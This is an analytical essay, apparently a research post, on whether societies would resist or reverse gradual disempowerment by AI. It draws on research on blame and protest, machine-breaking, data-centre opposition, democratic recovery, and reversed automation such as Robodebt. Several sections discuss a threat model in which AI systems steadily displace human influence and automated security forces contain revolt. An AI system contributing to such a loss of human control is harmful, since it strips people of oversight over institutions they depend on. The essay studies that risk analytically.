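2. Gradual disempowerment is a diffuse harm. Many actors produce it, and none of them causes it alone.
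3. Gradual disempowerment will therefore meet little organised resistance, even from people who notice it and dislike it.

An aggrandizer has no such protection. Erdoğan's opponents disagreed about tactics, but they knew whom they were opposing.

### Why movements look for an adversary

Gamson's *Talking Politics* (1992) compared news coverage with working people's conversations about four issues, including nuclear power and troubled industries. He looked for three beliefs that he thinks every protest movement offers its supporters. The first is a sense of injustice, which needs "motivated human actors" who bear some responsibility for the harm. The second is confidence that "we" can change things, and the third is an idea of who "we" are, usually in contrast to a "they". Without an adversary, Gamson argues, the target is likely to remain an abstraction, like hunger or disease. Polletta and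 Chen (2011) draw similar advice from research on how movements present their causes, which is that there should be a clear "we" and an obvious "they".

Gradual disempowerment is a difficult target for a movement of this kind. A tax office that automates to save money is hard to blame, and competition between firms can make the process look unstoppable. Separating "us" from "them" is also hard when the people losing influence include customers who like the software and pensioners who own shares in the company that makes it.

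Gamson doesn't claim that an adversary is all a movement needs, or that the lack of one explains most inaction. People also stay home because protest is risky, they doubt it will work, or a child is ill. Some join a protest because their friends are going, and decide what they believe afterwards. A movement against AI could therefore start before its members agree on whom to blame.

### Unpaid wages in Russia

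Russia in the 1990s is one of the best tests of whether blame matters. Employers across the country stopped paying wages on time. At the worst point, employers owed workers about $10 billion and the delays affected about 70 per cent of the workforce, but most Russians did not protest.

Javeline argues in *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003) that many unpaid Russian workers did not know whom to protest against. The government failed to pay firms for goods, so the firms could not pay their workers. Firms also failed to pay their taxes, which left the government unable to pay its own employees. A teacher could reasonably blame the president, parliament, the local authorities or foreign lenders.

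Javeline (2003), in *The Role of Blame in Collective Action*, used a 1998 survey of 2,026 Russian adults to test whether people mobilize without someone to blame. Those who blamed a specific culprit, or named someone specific who could solve the problem, protested more than those who did not.

Part of the explanation is that a protest against the wrong target is wasted. Suppose that a day of protest costs a worker 1, that winning back the wages is worth 5, and that a protest against the right target has a 40 per cent chance of success. Ignoring the temptation to let others protest instead, a worker who is sure of the target expects to gain 2, which is more than the day costs. A worker who thinks four targets are equally likely to be the right one expects only 0.5 from marching on one of them, and stays at home. Uncertainty also splits the crowd. If 20,000 angry workers divide evenly among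 four buildings, only 5,000 gather at each.

Javeline considers other explanations for the lack of protest. Some observers thought Russians were too poor to risk their jobs, while others thought they earned enough from informal work not to care. Weak trade unions were a better explanation, and Javeline accepts that they mattered. Workers' bargaining power explains less than one might expect, because teachers kept striking even though closing a school put far less pressure on the government than cutting off electricity did.

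The Russian evidence only partly supports the first premise. Javeline tested whether people who assign blame more specifically also protest more, but not whether complicated grievances produce less protest than simple ones. The argument about AI relies mainly on the second claim. A survey taken at one time also can't show whether blame came before protest, since strikers may have learned on the picket line whom to blame.

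Javeline also found, more encouragingly for organisers, that their efforts made a bigger difference to people whose ideas about blame were vague. People don't need to identify the true cause either, because they can still mobilise over a complicated problem if they think its cause is simple. A union that told disability claimants which minister had signed the software contract might mobilise many of them, even if that minister was only one of many people responsible.

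### How news coverage moves responsibility

Journalists influence whom people blame, often without accusing anyone. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic news, which covers a particular person or event, from thematic news, which describes a general trend and its background. In his experiments, he showed people news programmes that differed in one report. Those who saw an episodic report about a poor person were more likely to hold poor people responsible for poverty, while those who saw a thematic report were more likely to hold society or the government responsible. Unemployment was an exception, because most viewers blamed the economy or the government whichever report they saw.

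Television journalists prefer episodic stories, which are easier to film. A report about one translator who lost her work to AI could leave viewers wondering why she didn't retrain. A report on the whole translation trade would give them more reason to look to the government, but a chart of falling fees is less likely to make them angry. The unemployment result suggests that coverage of AI job losses might not lead many people to blame the workers, at least while they see those losses as unemployment rather than a personal failure to adapt.

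Newspapers can also blame several parties for one decision. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) examined coverage of General Motors' plan to close factories in the United States and Canada. Local papers gave more space to workers and their unions, while the financial press concentrated on the company's savings and on government policy. Outlets that focused more on politics contrasted the closures with Donald Trump's promises to save American jobs. Canadian papers described a backlash against both the Conservatives and the Liberals. Even though the company and the factories were identified, readers of different papers could reach different conclusions about who was responsible.

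### Responsibility without fault

The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that people could be responsible for an injustice without being to blame for it. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer is converting her building. The flats she can afford are too far from her job for her to commute without a car, so she spends her savings on one. She then finds a flat but cannot pay the deposit of three months' rent. Sandy and her children may become homeless, although nobody has broken the law or treated her with particular malice.

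Looking for a guilty party works for crimes, but not for gradual disempowerment. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, argues that obligations of justice arise from the social processes that connect people, even if they don't live under the same constitution. On her account, everyone whose ordinary actions help produce an unjust result shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. Accepting this responsibility doesn't mean admitting guilt, because it concerns what people do next. People who have more power to change the result, or who benefit more from it, have to do more.

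Young's account fits gradual disempowerment well. A customer who uses a bank's chatbot has done nothing wrong but could still join a campaign to keep staffed branches open. The bank's directors and the minister who regulates it would have to do more.

Critics have raised two objections to the account. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that people are responsible because they meet some more basic condition, such as benefiting from the injustice or being able to do something about it, rather than because they take part in the process that causes it. Most participants meet such a condition, but someone who never uses AI could meet one too, and so have a duty to act. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down real culpability, such as that of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. The same objection applies to AI,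 because saying that everybody shares the responsibility would play down the culpability of a company that had lobbied against every rule.

Young's argument is about what people ought to do, so it can't show that they will do it. The movement against sweatshops, which inspired her, is mixed evidence. It persuaded many shoppers that they had some responsibility for conditions in distant factories, without accusing them of a crime. But its campaigners also singled out famous brands, especially Nike, even though they had a theory available that didn't need a villain.

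### Blaming foreigners for automation

The second premise rests on the assumption that people have no one to blame when a harm has no single cause. Research on lost factory jobs suggests that people often find a culprit anyway, and that they may pick the wrong one.

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, point out that automation and changes in demand have affected American manufacturing jobs much more than imports have. They cite an estimate that Chinese imports accounted for about 10 per cent of the manufacturing jobs lost in the 2000s, or nearly 20 per cent at most if indirect effects are included. Yet trade gets far more political attention than automation or changes in demand.

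To find out why, they asked 5,685 Americans to read an invented news article about a clothing factory with 900 workers. In a control version, the factory announced its plans for the year. In six others, it faced closure because of new technology, falling demand, bad management, production moving to France, production moving to Cambodia, or production moving to Cambodia with a mention of labour abuses there. Respondents then chose one government response.

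| Preferred response | Control article | Factory faces closure (average of six versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 19% | 10% |
| Give workers financial help | 70% | 69% |
| Restrict clothing imports | 9% | 20% |

Support for import limits rose even when the article respondents read attributed the closure to technology or falling demand. It rose two to three times as much when the article said the work was going abroad, and naming Cambodia instead of France as the destination added six percentage points. When the article blamed bad management, more people wanted to help the workers, but support for import limits, which would also have helped the managers, rose little. The harm to the workers was the same each time, so respondents were reacting partly to who had caused it.

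The experiment may exaggerate how readily people blame foreigners for automation, because respondents couldn't choose to tax or restrict the machines. Anyone angry about the technology had to pick import limits, financial help or nothing.

Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame*, looked for the same pattern in real occupations. She used the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, and scored each worker's job from 0 to 1 for its risk of automation. She controlled for education, income, party, nationalism, exposure to imports and other factors. Workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more hostile to immigration and trade. Her coefficients imply that the odds of a more restrictive answer are about 58 per cent higher on immigration, and 38 per cent higher on free trade agreements, at the highest risk than at the lowest. Automation risk was not significantly linked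 to views on outsourcing, perhaps because 70 per cent of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

Imports might threaten some of these workers directly, so Wu repeated the analysis for jobs with little foreign competition, such as teaching and waiting tables. The pattern remained and now included outsourcing. That makes scapegoating a more likely explanation, but the evidence is still correlational. Wu inferred misplaced blame from people's views on policy and did not ask them who was threatening their jobs.

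Wu suggests several reasons foreigners get the blame. A factory that moves abroad makes a better news story than one that gradually installs robots, and politicians can promise a tariff or a border wall. They would struggle to win support for a ban on better machines, since most Americans thought technology improved their lives. In the 2016 survey, only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

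Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) observe that a better safety net would help workers whether they lost their jobs to robots or to foreign factories, but voters and politicians keep asking which is more to blame. In *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, Mutz (2021) ran two experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, that varied whether people attributed job losses to trade or to automation. The attribution affected their support for trade, how strong their negative emotions were, and their belief that tariffs could bring the jobs back. Blaming trade for even one lost job increased white Americans' sense of national superiority.

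Correcting the mistake is harder than this suggests. In three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), telling people about the threat of automation neither reduced their opposition to globalisation nor increased their support for preparing workers for new technology. Perhaps people consider the cause when they judge a particular job loss, as in Mutz's experiments, but don't change their general views when they receive general information.

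Correcting people's mistaken blame may also leave them with no one to blame. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) surveyed 2,977 Americans who read about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workers. One version of the article gave no reason, and another said machines would replace them. When the article gave no reason, respondents who reported having lost a job to robots or foreign competition were more likely than others to support tariffs and immigration limits. That difference disappeared when the article mentioned machines. But on average, mentioning automation did not increase support for any of the policies offered, including higher taxes on firms and stricter regulation. It made people more likely to think the company was justified, and more worried about American jobs in general, though not about their own.

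Contrary to the prediction of little resistance, these studies suggest that people who lose out to automation may resist strongly but aim at targets that have little effect on it. For example, a tariff on clothing does not stop a benefits office from buying software. Such misdirected resistance may be worse than little resistance for people trying to keep their influence.

But AI may be easier to blame than industrial robots were. Few Americans could have named a robot manufacturer in 2016, whereas OpenAI and its chief executive are widely known. The polls taken before and after the Hugging Face break-in also suggest that the fondness for technology Wu describes may no longer protect AI from blame.

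### The Luddites and Captain Swing

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to the pessimistic argument. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He says their scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse.

Jedlička argues that people react to what they think is happening, whether or not they are right. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will leave people powerless could produce laws, strikes or revolts that stop it from doing so. He calls this a "social singularity", meaning that the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology, possibly before it arrives. In a footnote on layoffs, he says that whether AI caused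 them matters less than who or what the public holds responsible. Javeline reached a similar conclusion about unpaid wages.

Jedlička's main historical examples are English machine-breakers such as the Luddites, textile workers who attacked machinery in 1811 and 1812. He mentions power looms, the main target in Lancashire, but the attacks began with knitting frames in Nottinghamshire. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. After trials at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men.

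In the Swing Riots, which peaked in the autumn and winter of 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. Farmers received threatening letters signed with the name of a fictitious "Captain Swing". The authorities hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia.

Jedlička says that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history *Captain Swing* (1969) he cites, judged the Swing riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the nineteenth century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

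People in both revolts mobilized without a single culprit to blame for industrialisation. The machine-breakers attacked nearby machines with known owners, which counts against the second premise. But those machines were unusually easy to find and destroy. A labourer could break a threshing machine in a farmer's barn with a hammer, whereas the software that replaces a caseworker runs on servers that may be in another country, and the office can restore it from a copy.

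### What defenders of the hypothesis can answer

Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and stop what was happening. They point to competition and corporate lobbying, and suggest that AI could also give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for people to coordinate. They also expect automated security forces to contain a revolt, as Jedlička acknowledges, so their scenario allows for opposition that fails.

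The Luddites support that reply better than they support Jedlička's objection. They were organised and angry, and they lost to a government that still needed human soldiers and taxpayers. A government that needed neither would have had even less reason to compromise. But repression does not always work. The Swing rioters were less organised and also faced harsh punishment, yet they kept many of the machines away for years.

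Jedlička's own predictions also give defenders some support. He expects AI to create a large group of people whose living depends on it, from data-centre staff to investors, and suggests that they could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" with money and political power. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt. If so, the revolt's success would depend heavily on its timing. A general strike could force concessions while hospitals, ports and ministries still need their staff, but it might have little effect once they have automated most of the work.

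Jedlička notes, however, that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than farm labourers were. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, which may soften the impact, so AI's opponents could lose in one country without losing everywhere.

### Opposition in 2025 and 2026

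The spread of AI has met opposition over the past two years, and the most successful campaigns have been against the data centres it runs on. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked by March 2025, and another $46 billion that it had delayed. In the next three months, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed.

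Stopping one site does not always stop the project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against Project Blue, a large complex that residents feared would use too much water and power. The developer went ahead with plans to build on the same land, which lies outside the city limits, with a cooling system that needed less water. The blocked projects are also small compared with the industry's spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and $18 billion of blocked projects would be under 5 per cent of that.

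Data centres were also becoming an election issue. In November 2025 two Democrats won seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a major theme. A year later, nearly all the local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. The ballot measures are better evidence of opposition than the congressional results, because people were voting on data centres rather than for a party.

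Data centre proposals give opponents most of what Gamson thinks a movement needs. Each proposal has an address and a developer, a council can refuse it, and the neighbours already form a "we". This opposition has grown around the most visible part of an otherwise diffuse process, while nobody protests at the benefits office in another state that will use the computers.

Strikes have had identifiable targets too. Jedlička cites the Hollywood writers, whose 2023 strike won limits on studios' use of AI. Video game performers were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over digital copies of their voices and movements. The resulting agreement requires companies to get performers' consent before using such copies. It also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, which prevents companies from using the copies to produce new material.

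### Did AI take the job?

Layoffs are a less reliable basis for a movement because people disagree about how many of them AI has caused. American employers attributed about 55,000 of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI, or about 4.5 per cent of the 1.2 million announced that year, according to the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

The figure could be too high, because employers may mention AI to impress investors when the real reason is weak sales. It could also be too low, because a firm that automates and then leaves vacancies unfilled has no layoffs to report. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file mass layoff notices whether automation was a reason, and none said it was during the rest of that year.

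The reason for job cuts can be unclear even within one company. When Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, it told staff that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least for the moment, and attributed them to the company's culture.

If Jedlička is right that perceived responsibility matters most, an accurate count would not determine the political response. But employers can influence that perception. Ladreit's respondents thought a company more justified in laying off workers when they read that machines would replace those workers. An employer that blames AI can therefore make its own decision look like progress, which leaves the laid-off workers without the motivated human actor that, according to Gamson, their protest needs.

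### Are people defending their influence?

Most of these campaigns are about more immediate concerns than a loss of influence. People who oppose a data centre usually talk about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland, and workers want to keep their jobs and get paid for their work. One exception is Senator Bernie Sanders, who called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025 and argued that it would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology.

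A campaign can protect people's influence without aiming to. Swing rioters wanted winter work and better pay, but by breaking machines they also kept farmers dependent on labourers. Similarly, a town that blocks a data centre to save water leaves the industry with a little less computing power for replacing people.

However, companies can often settle the more immediate grievance cheaply. Suppose a $1 billion data centre would raise electricity bills by $300 a year in a town of 10,000 households. The developer could refund the whole increase for $3 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of the construction cost. Many opponents would reasonably accept, and the data centre would go into service. A demand to keep people in charge of benefit claims is harder to settle with money, but it is also harder to organise around, because few claimants would see a difference in their next payment.

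The video game performers went on strike over a familiar grievance, the use of their work without permission, and won a rule that makes it harder for companies to do without them in the next strike.

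## Can the loss be reversed in the same way?

The video game performers won their new rule while companies still needed them for the next game. Winning back influence after losing it is harder. Opponents of aggrandizers have often done so, because an aggrandizer holds an office that somebody else can win.

Bermeo sees reason for hope in the slow pace of backsliding. A coup can disable every check at once, whereas incremental change leaves "mixed landscapes" in which some institutions can still correct others. In December 2015, for example, Ecuador's legislature, which Correa's party controlled, abolished presidential term limits. Voters restored them in a referendum in February 2018, after Correa had left office and fallen out with his successor.

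However, no particular institution can guarantee this. *Autocratic Counterfactuals* (van Lit, 2026) compares 50 episodes in which elected leaders weakened democracy with similar countries where this did not happen. Lower ideological polarisation made backsliding less likely to begin, but no single formal institution, such as a strong court, had a comparable effect. Since a court can't prevent backsliding alone, it probably can't repair the damage alone either.

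### How often countries recover

The best counts come from V-Dem, the institute behind the democracy index. It uses "autocratization" for any substantial loss of democracy, so its figures include coups and foreign occupations as well as executive aggrandizement. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies declines of at least 0.10 on a 0-to-1 index that were followed within five years by the start of a rise of at least 0.10. V-Dem now calls these reversals U-turns.

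Nord and colleagues found that 98 of the 204 declines that had ended by 2022 were reversed, or 48 per cent. Since the mid-1990s the share has been higher, at 32 of 46, or 70 per cent. In the published version (2025), the two shares are 52 and 73 per cent. Some of the older cases are European countries that regained their democracy after the Nazi occupation, which is very different from voting out a president.

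Declines that began in democracies are more relevant here. A January 2025 policy brief from V-Dem counts 99 of them since 1900, including 64 since 1994. Of the 49 recent declines with a known outcome, 8 stopped before democracy broke down. Democracy broke down in the other 41, but about 54 per cent of those, or roughly 22, later returned to democracy. So democracy survived or returned in about 30 of the 49 cases, at least for a while.

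Speed seems to matter a great deal. Successful reversals typically came within four to six years of the start of the decline. No democracy that broke down had returned to its earlier level after a decline of more than a decade, with Bolivia as a possible exception. Hungary will test this pattern. Voters removed Orbán in April 2026 after sixteen years in power, five months after *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) listed Hungary among the countries where democracy had "collapsed entirely". The new government has a two-thirds majority in parliament, but *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) points out that Orbán's party designed the old system to outlast its time in office.

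Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, think the U-turn figures are too optimistic. In just over half of the U-turns up to 2022 that returned a country to roughly its starting level, the country was not a democracy at either the start or the end. Of the countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, nearly 90 per cent failed to stay at their regained level for five years. Only Mali and Malawi did, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. Before 1994, most such recoveries lasted. The test is strict, since a country can fail it without becoming an autocracy again, but the result is consistent with Somer and McCoy's finding that only four of 25 backsliders had fully recovered.

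Bianchi and colleagues give two main domestic reasons: loyalists of the old government remain in the courts and agencies, and new leaders are tempted to keep the powers they inherit. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers. Three years later he dismissed the prime minister and tried to replace him with Mahinda Rajapaksa, the president he had defeated.

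Winning back an office is therefore fairly common, but repairing the damage is much rarer.

### What would count as winning back the office?

An election that removes an aggrandizer also installs a successor who can start work the next day. Switching off an AI system doesn't supply a replacement, so a benefits office that ended its software contract would regain its authority over claims but could use it only if it still had staff who knew how to decide them.

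The closest AI equivalent to Bermeo's mixed landscape would be a country where people still did the work in some offices, firms or regions. Those places could lend staff to others, train recruits and show that the software was not the only option.

The political will to reverse the loss could be harder to find. Chong and Gradstein's *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* explains democratic recoveries partly by a backlash against concentrated power. If hundreds of offices had each bought their own software, power would not be visibly concentrated anywhere.

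People have, however, undone automation and outsourcing in particular places, sometimes after serious harm:

| Case | Began | Who forced the reversal | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2016 | A former student and her legal aid lawyers | Over 3 years |
| Fraud-risk model for childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2013 | A lawyer, journalists, members of parliament and the privacy regulator | About 7 years |
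| Private probation companies, England and Wales | 2015 | Inspectors and auditors | 4 years to the decision, 2 more to carry it out |
| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot, Australia | 2025 | The staff union | About a month |

### No incumbent to remove

The two welfare cases suggest that people can get rid of a particular system without replacing the government. Robodebt ended under the same coalition that had introduced it. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled repeatedly from March 2017 that the debts had no legal basis, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It conceded only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken, sued in the Federal Court. The next year it announced refunds of A$721 million. Labor's election victory in 2022 led to a royal commission, but the scheme had ended two years earlier.

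In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back their childcare benefits. A risk-scoring model that counted foreign nationality as a warning sign helped choose whom to investigate, though officials and harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, after the tax office had stopped using the model. Mark Rutte's party then won the March election, and he remained prime minister.

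Both systems were unlawful and had an owner whom people could sue or question in parliament. The lack of an incumbent matters more when opponents need to remove many systems, because they must do it one by one. If one in a hundred of the 3,611 AI uses that American federal agencies listed in April 2026 needed a lawsuit like Amato's, opponents would have to bring 36 lawsuits. But no country has yet tried to reverse automation across its whole government, so nobody knows whether case-by-case reversal would be too slow.

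### Lost skills and staff

Robodebt was easy to switch off in one respect. It only demanded money, so the government could stop it without replacing it. If a government switched off the software that pays pensions, it would need staff to pay them instead.

The probation service shows how hard it can be to rebuild a workforce. In 2015 private companies took over the supervision of lower-risk offenders in England and Wales. The chief inspector called the arrangement "irredeemably flawed" in 2019, and in June 2021 the Conservatives, who had led the government that introduced it, brought the work back into the public sector. Thousands of the companies' employees moved across, but the inspectorate was still reporting serious staff shortages two years later.

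Outsourcing moves skilled people to another employer, so a government can hire them back. Paris did this in 2010, when it took back its water supply after 25 years of private operation and hired many of the companies' workers. Automation may leave no such workforce to hire. Commonwealth Bank could offer 45 call-centre workers their jobs back in August 2025 because it had announced the cuts only the month before.

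Skills can also fade in people who keep their jobs. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using AI in other colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent a few months after. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall, and the researchers didn't test whether the skill returns.

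Recovery time depends heavily on how many skilled people remain. The hypothetical benefits office originally had enough work for about 21 full-time caseworkers, but by year five it had enough for less than half of one. Suppose it kept one experienced caseworker, each caseworker can train two recruits a year, and those recruits can train others the year after.

| Experienced caseworkers left | Years until the office has 21 |
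|---|---|
| 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | Never, without help from outside |

An office with nobody left to teach a job could borrow a trainer from another office, unless the others had automated at the same time. Researchers have observed staff shortages and fading skills, but it is still only a prediction that a whole country could have nobody left to teach a job.

### Dependence on the systems

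Sometimes an organization still can't do without a system that everyone agrees has done great harm. Britain's Post Office began introducing the Horizon accounting system, now run by Fujitsu, in 1999. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing from branches, and courts convicted more than 900 branch operators. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs could have caused the shortfalls. In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions with a single act. But at the end of 2025 the branches were still using Horizon, because the project to replace it was late and over budget.

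Horizon is not AI, and it shows the dependence of only one company. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar dependence on a much larger scale. They argue that limits on AI will often mean giving up something valuable, and that the more valuable it is, the harder firms will try to get round the limits. A single office could probably afford 21 caseworkers, but a country that had automated its hospitals, ports and tax collection, as none yet has, would have to find money and people for all of them at once, perhaps while its tax revenue came from the AI it wanted to remove.

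### Competitors abroad

Welfare agencies have no foreign rivals, so Robodebt and the Dutch affair are not evidence about international competition. Tesla, which does have foreign rivals, was missing its Model 3 production targets in spring 2018 when it removed some of its machinery and relied more on workers. Elon Musk called the excessive automation a mistake and said humans were "underrated".

Competition encouraged that reversal, because the machines were doing worse than people. Commonwealth Bank brought back its staff for a similar reason, after calls kept piling up. Neither case shows what happens when the machines do better and people want to remove them anyway, for example to keep a skill or a check on power. Kulveit and colleagues predict that if some countries forgo AI's economic benefits for such reasons, the states with the most disempowered people could end up with the strongest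 economies.

There are early signs of this pressure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, partly because it worried about European companies' competitiveness. But postponing a rule before it takes effect is quite different from abandoning a reversal under foreign pressure, and there is no clear case of the latter with AI.

### Could the loss be irreversible?

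Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible", but they believe people can still intervene. Of the four obstacles, lost skills and economic dependence have already made individual systems hard to withdraw. The lack of an incumbent and competition from abroad are still mostly predictions.

Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". He points out that technologies often become locked in through sunk costs, habits and the need to coordinate with others, rather than because they are better. Lock-in may also differ between countries, since the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently.

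One of his examples, railway gauges, supports both sides. The Gauge Act of 1846 made a single width the rule for most new lines in Britain. The Great Western Railway had built its tracks wider and didn't finish converting them until 1892. So even an expensive network can change, though this one took 46 years. But the company was adopting its neighbours' standard, and it would be harder for a country to give up AI on its own while its neighbours kept using it.

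If countries automate at different speeds, the slower ones could keep people who can train others, like a benefits office that had kept its caseworkers. This would help only if those countries stayed rich and secure enough to resist pressure to catch up. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect countries to take different paths but does not show that the differences would survive intense competition.

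In the most extreme scenario, the loss is irreversible almost by definition, because people without any influence can't reverse anything themselves. They would have to rely on the AI systems, or on whoever controlled those systems, to give the influence back. The important disagreement is about whether societies would start to reverse the loss before reaching that point.

The successful reversals all happened while courts, unions, voters and skilled workers still had some power. They are therefore good evidence that people can undo automation early, but very weak evidence that they could do it late. V-Dem's ten-year pattern also favours acting early, but there is no reason to expect the same deadline for AI, and the benefits office could lose its last experienced caseworker well before ten years have passed.
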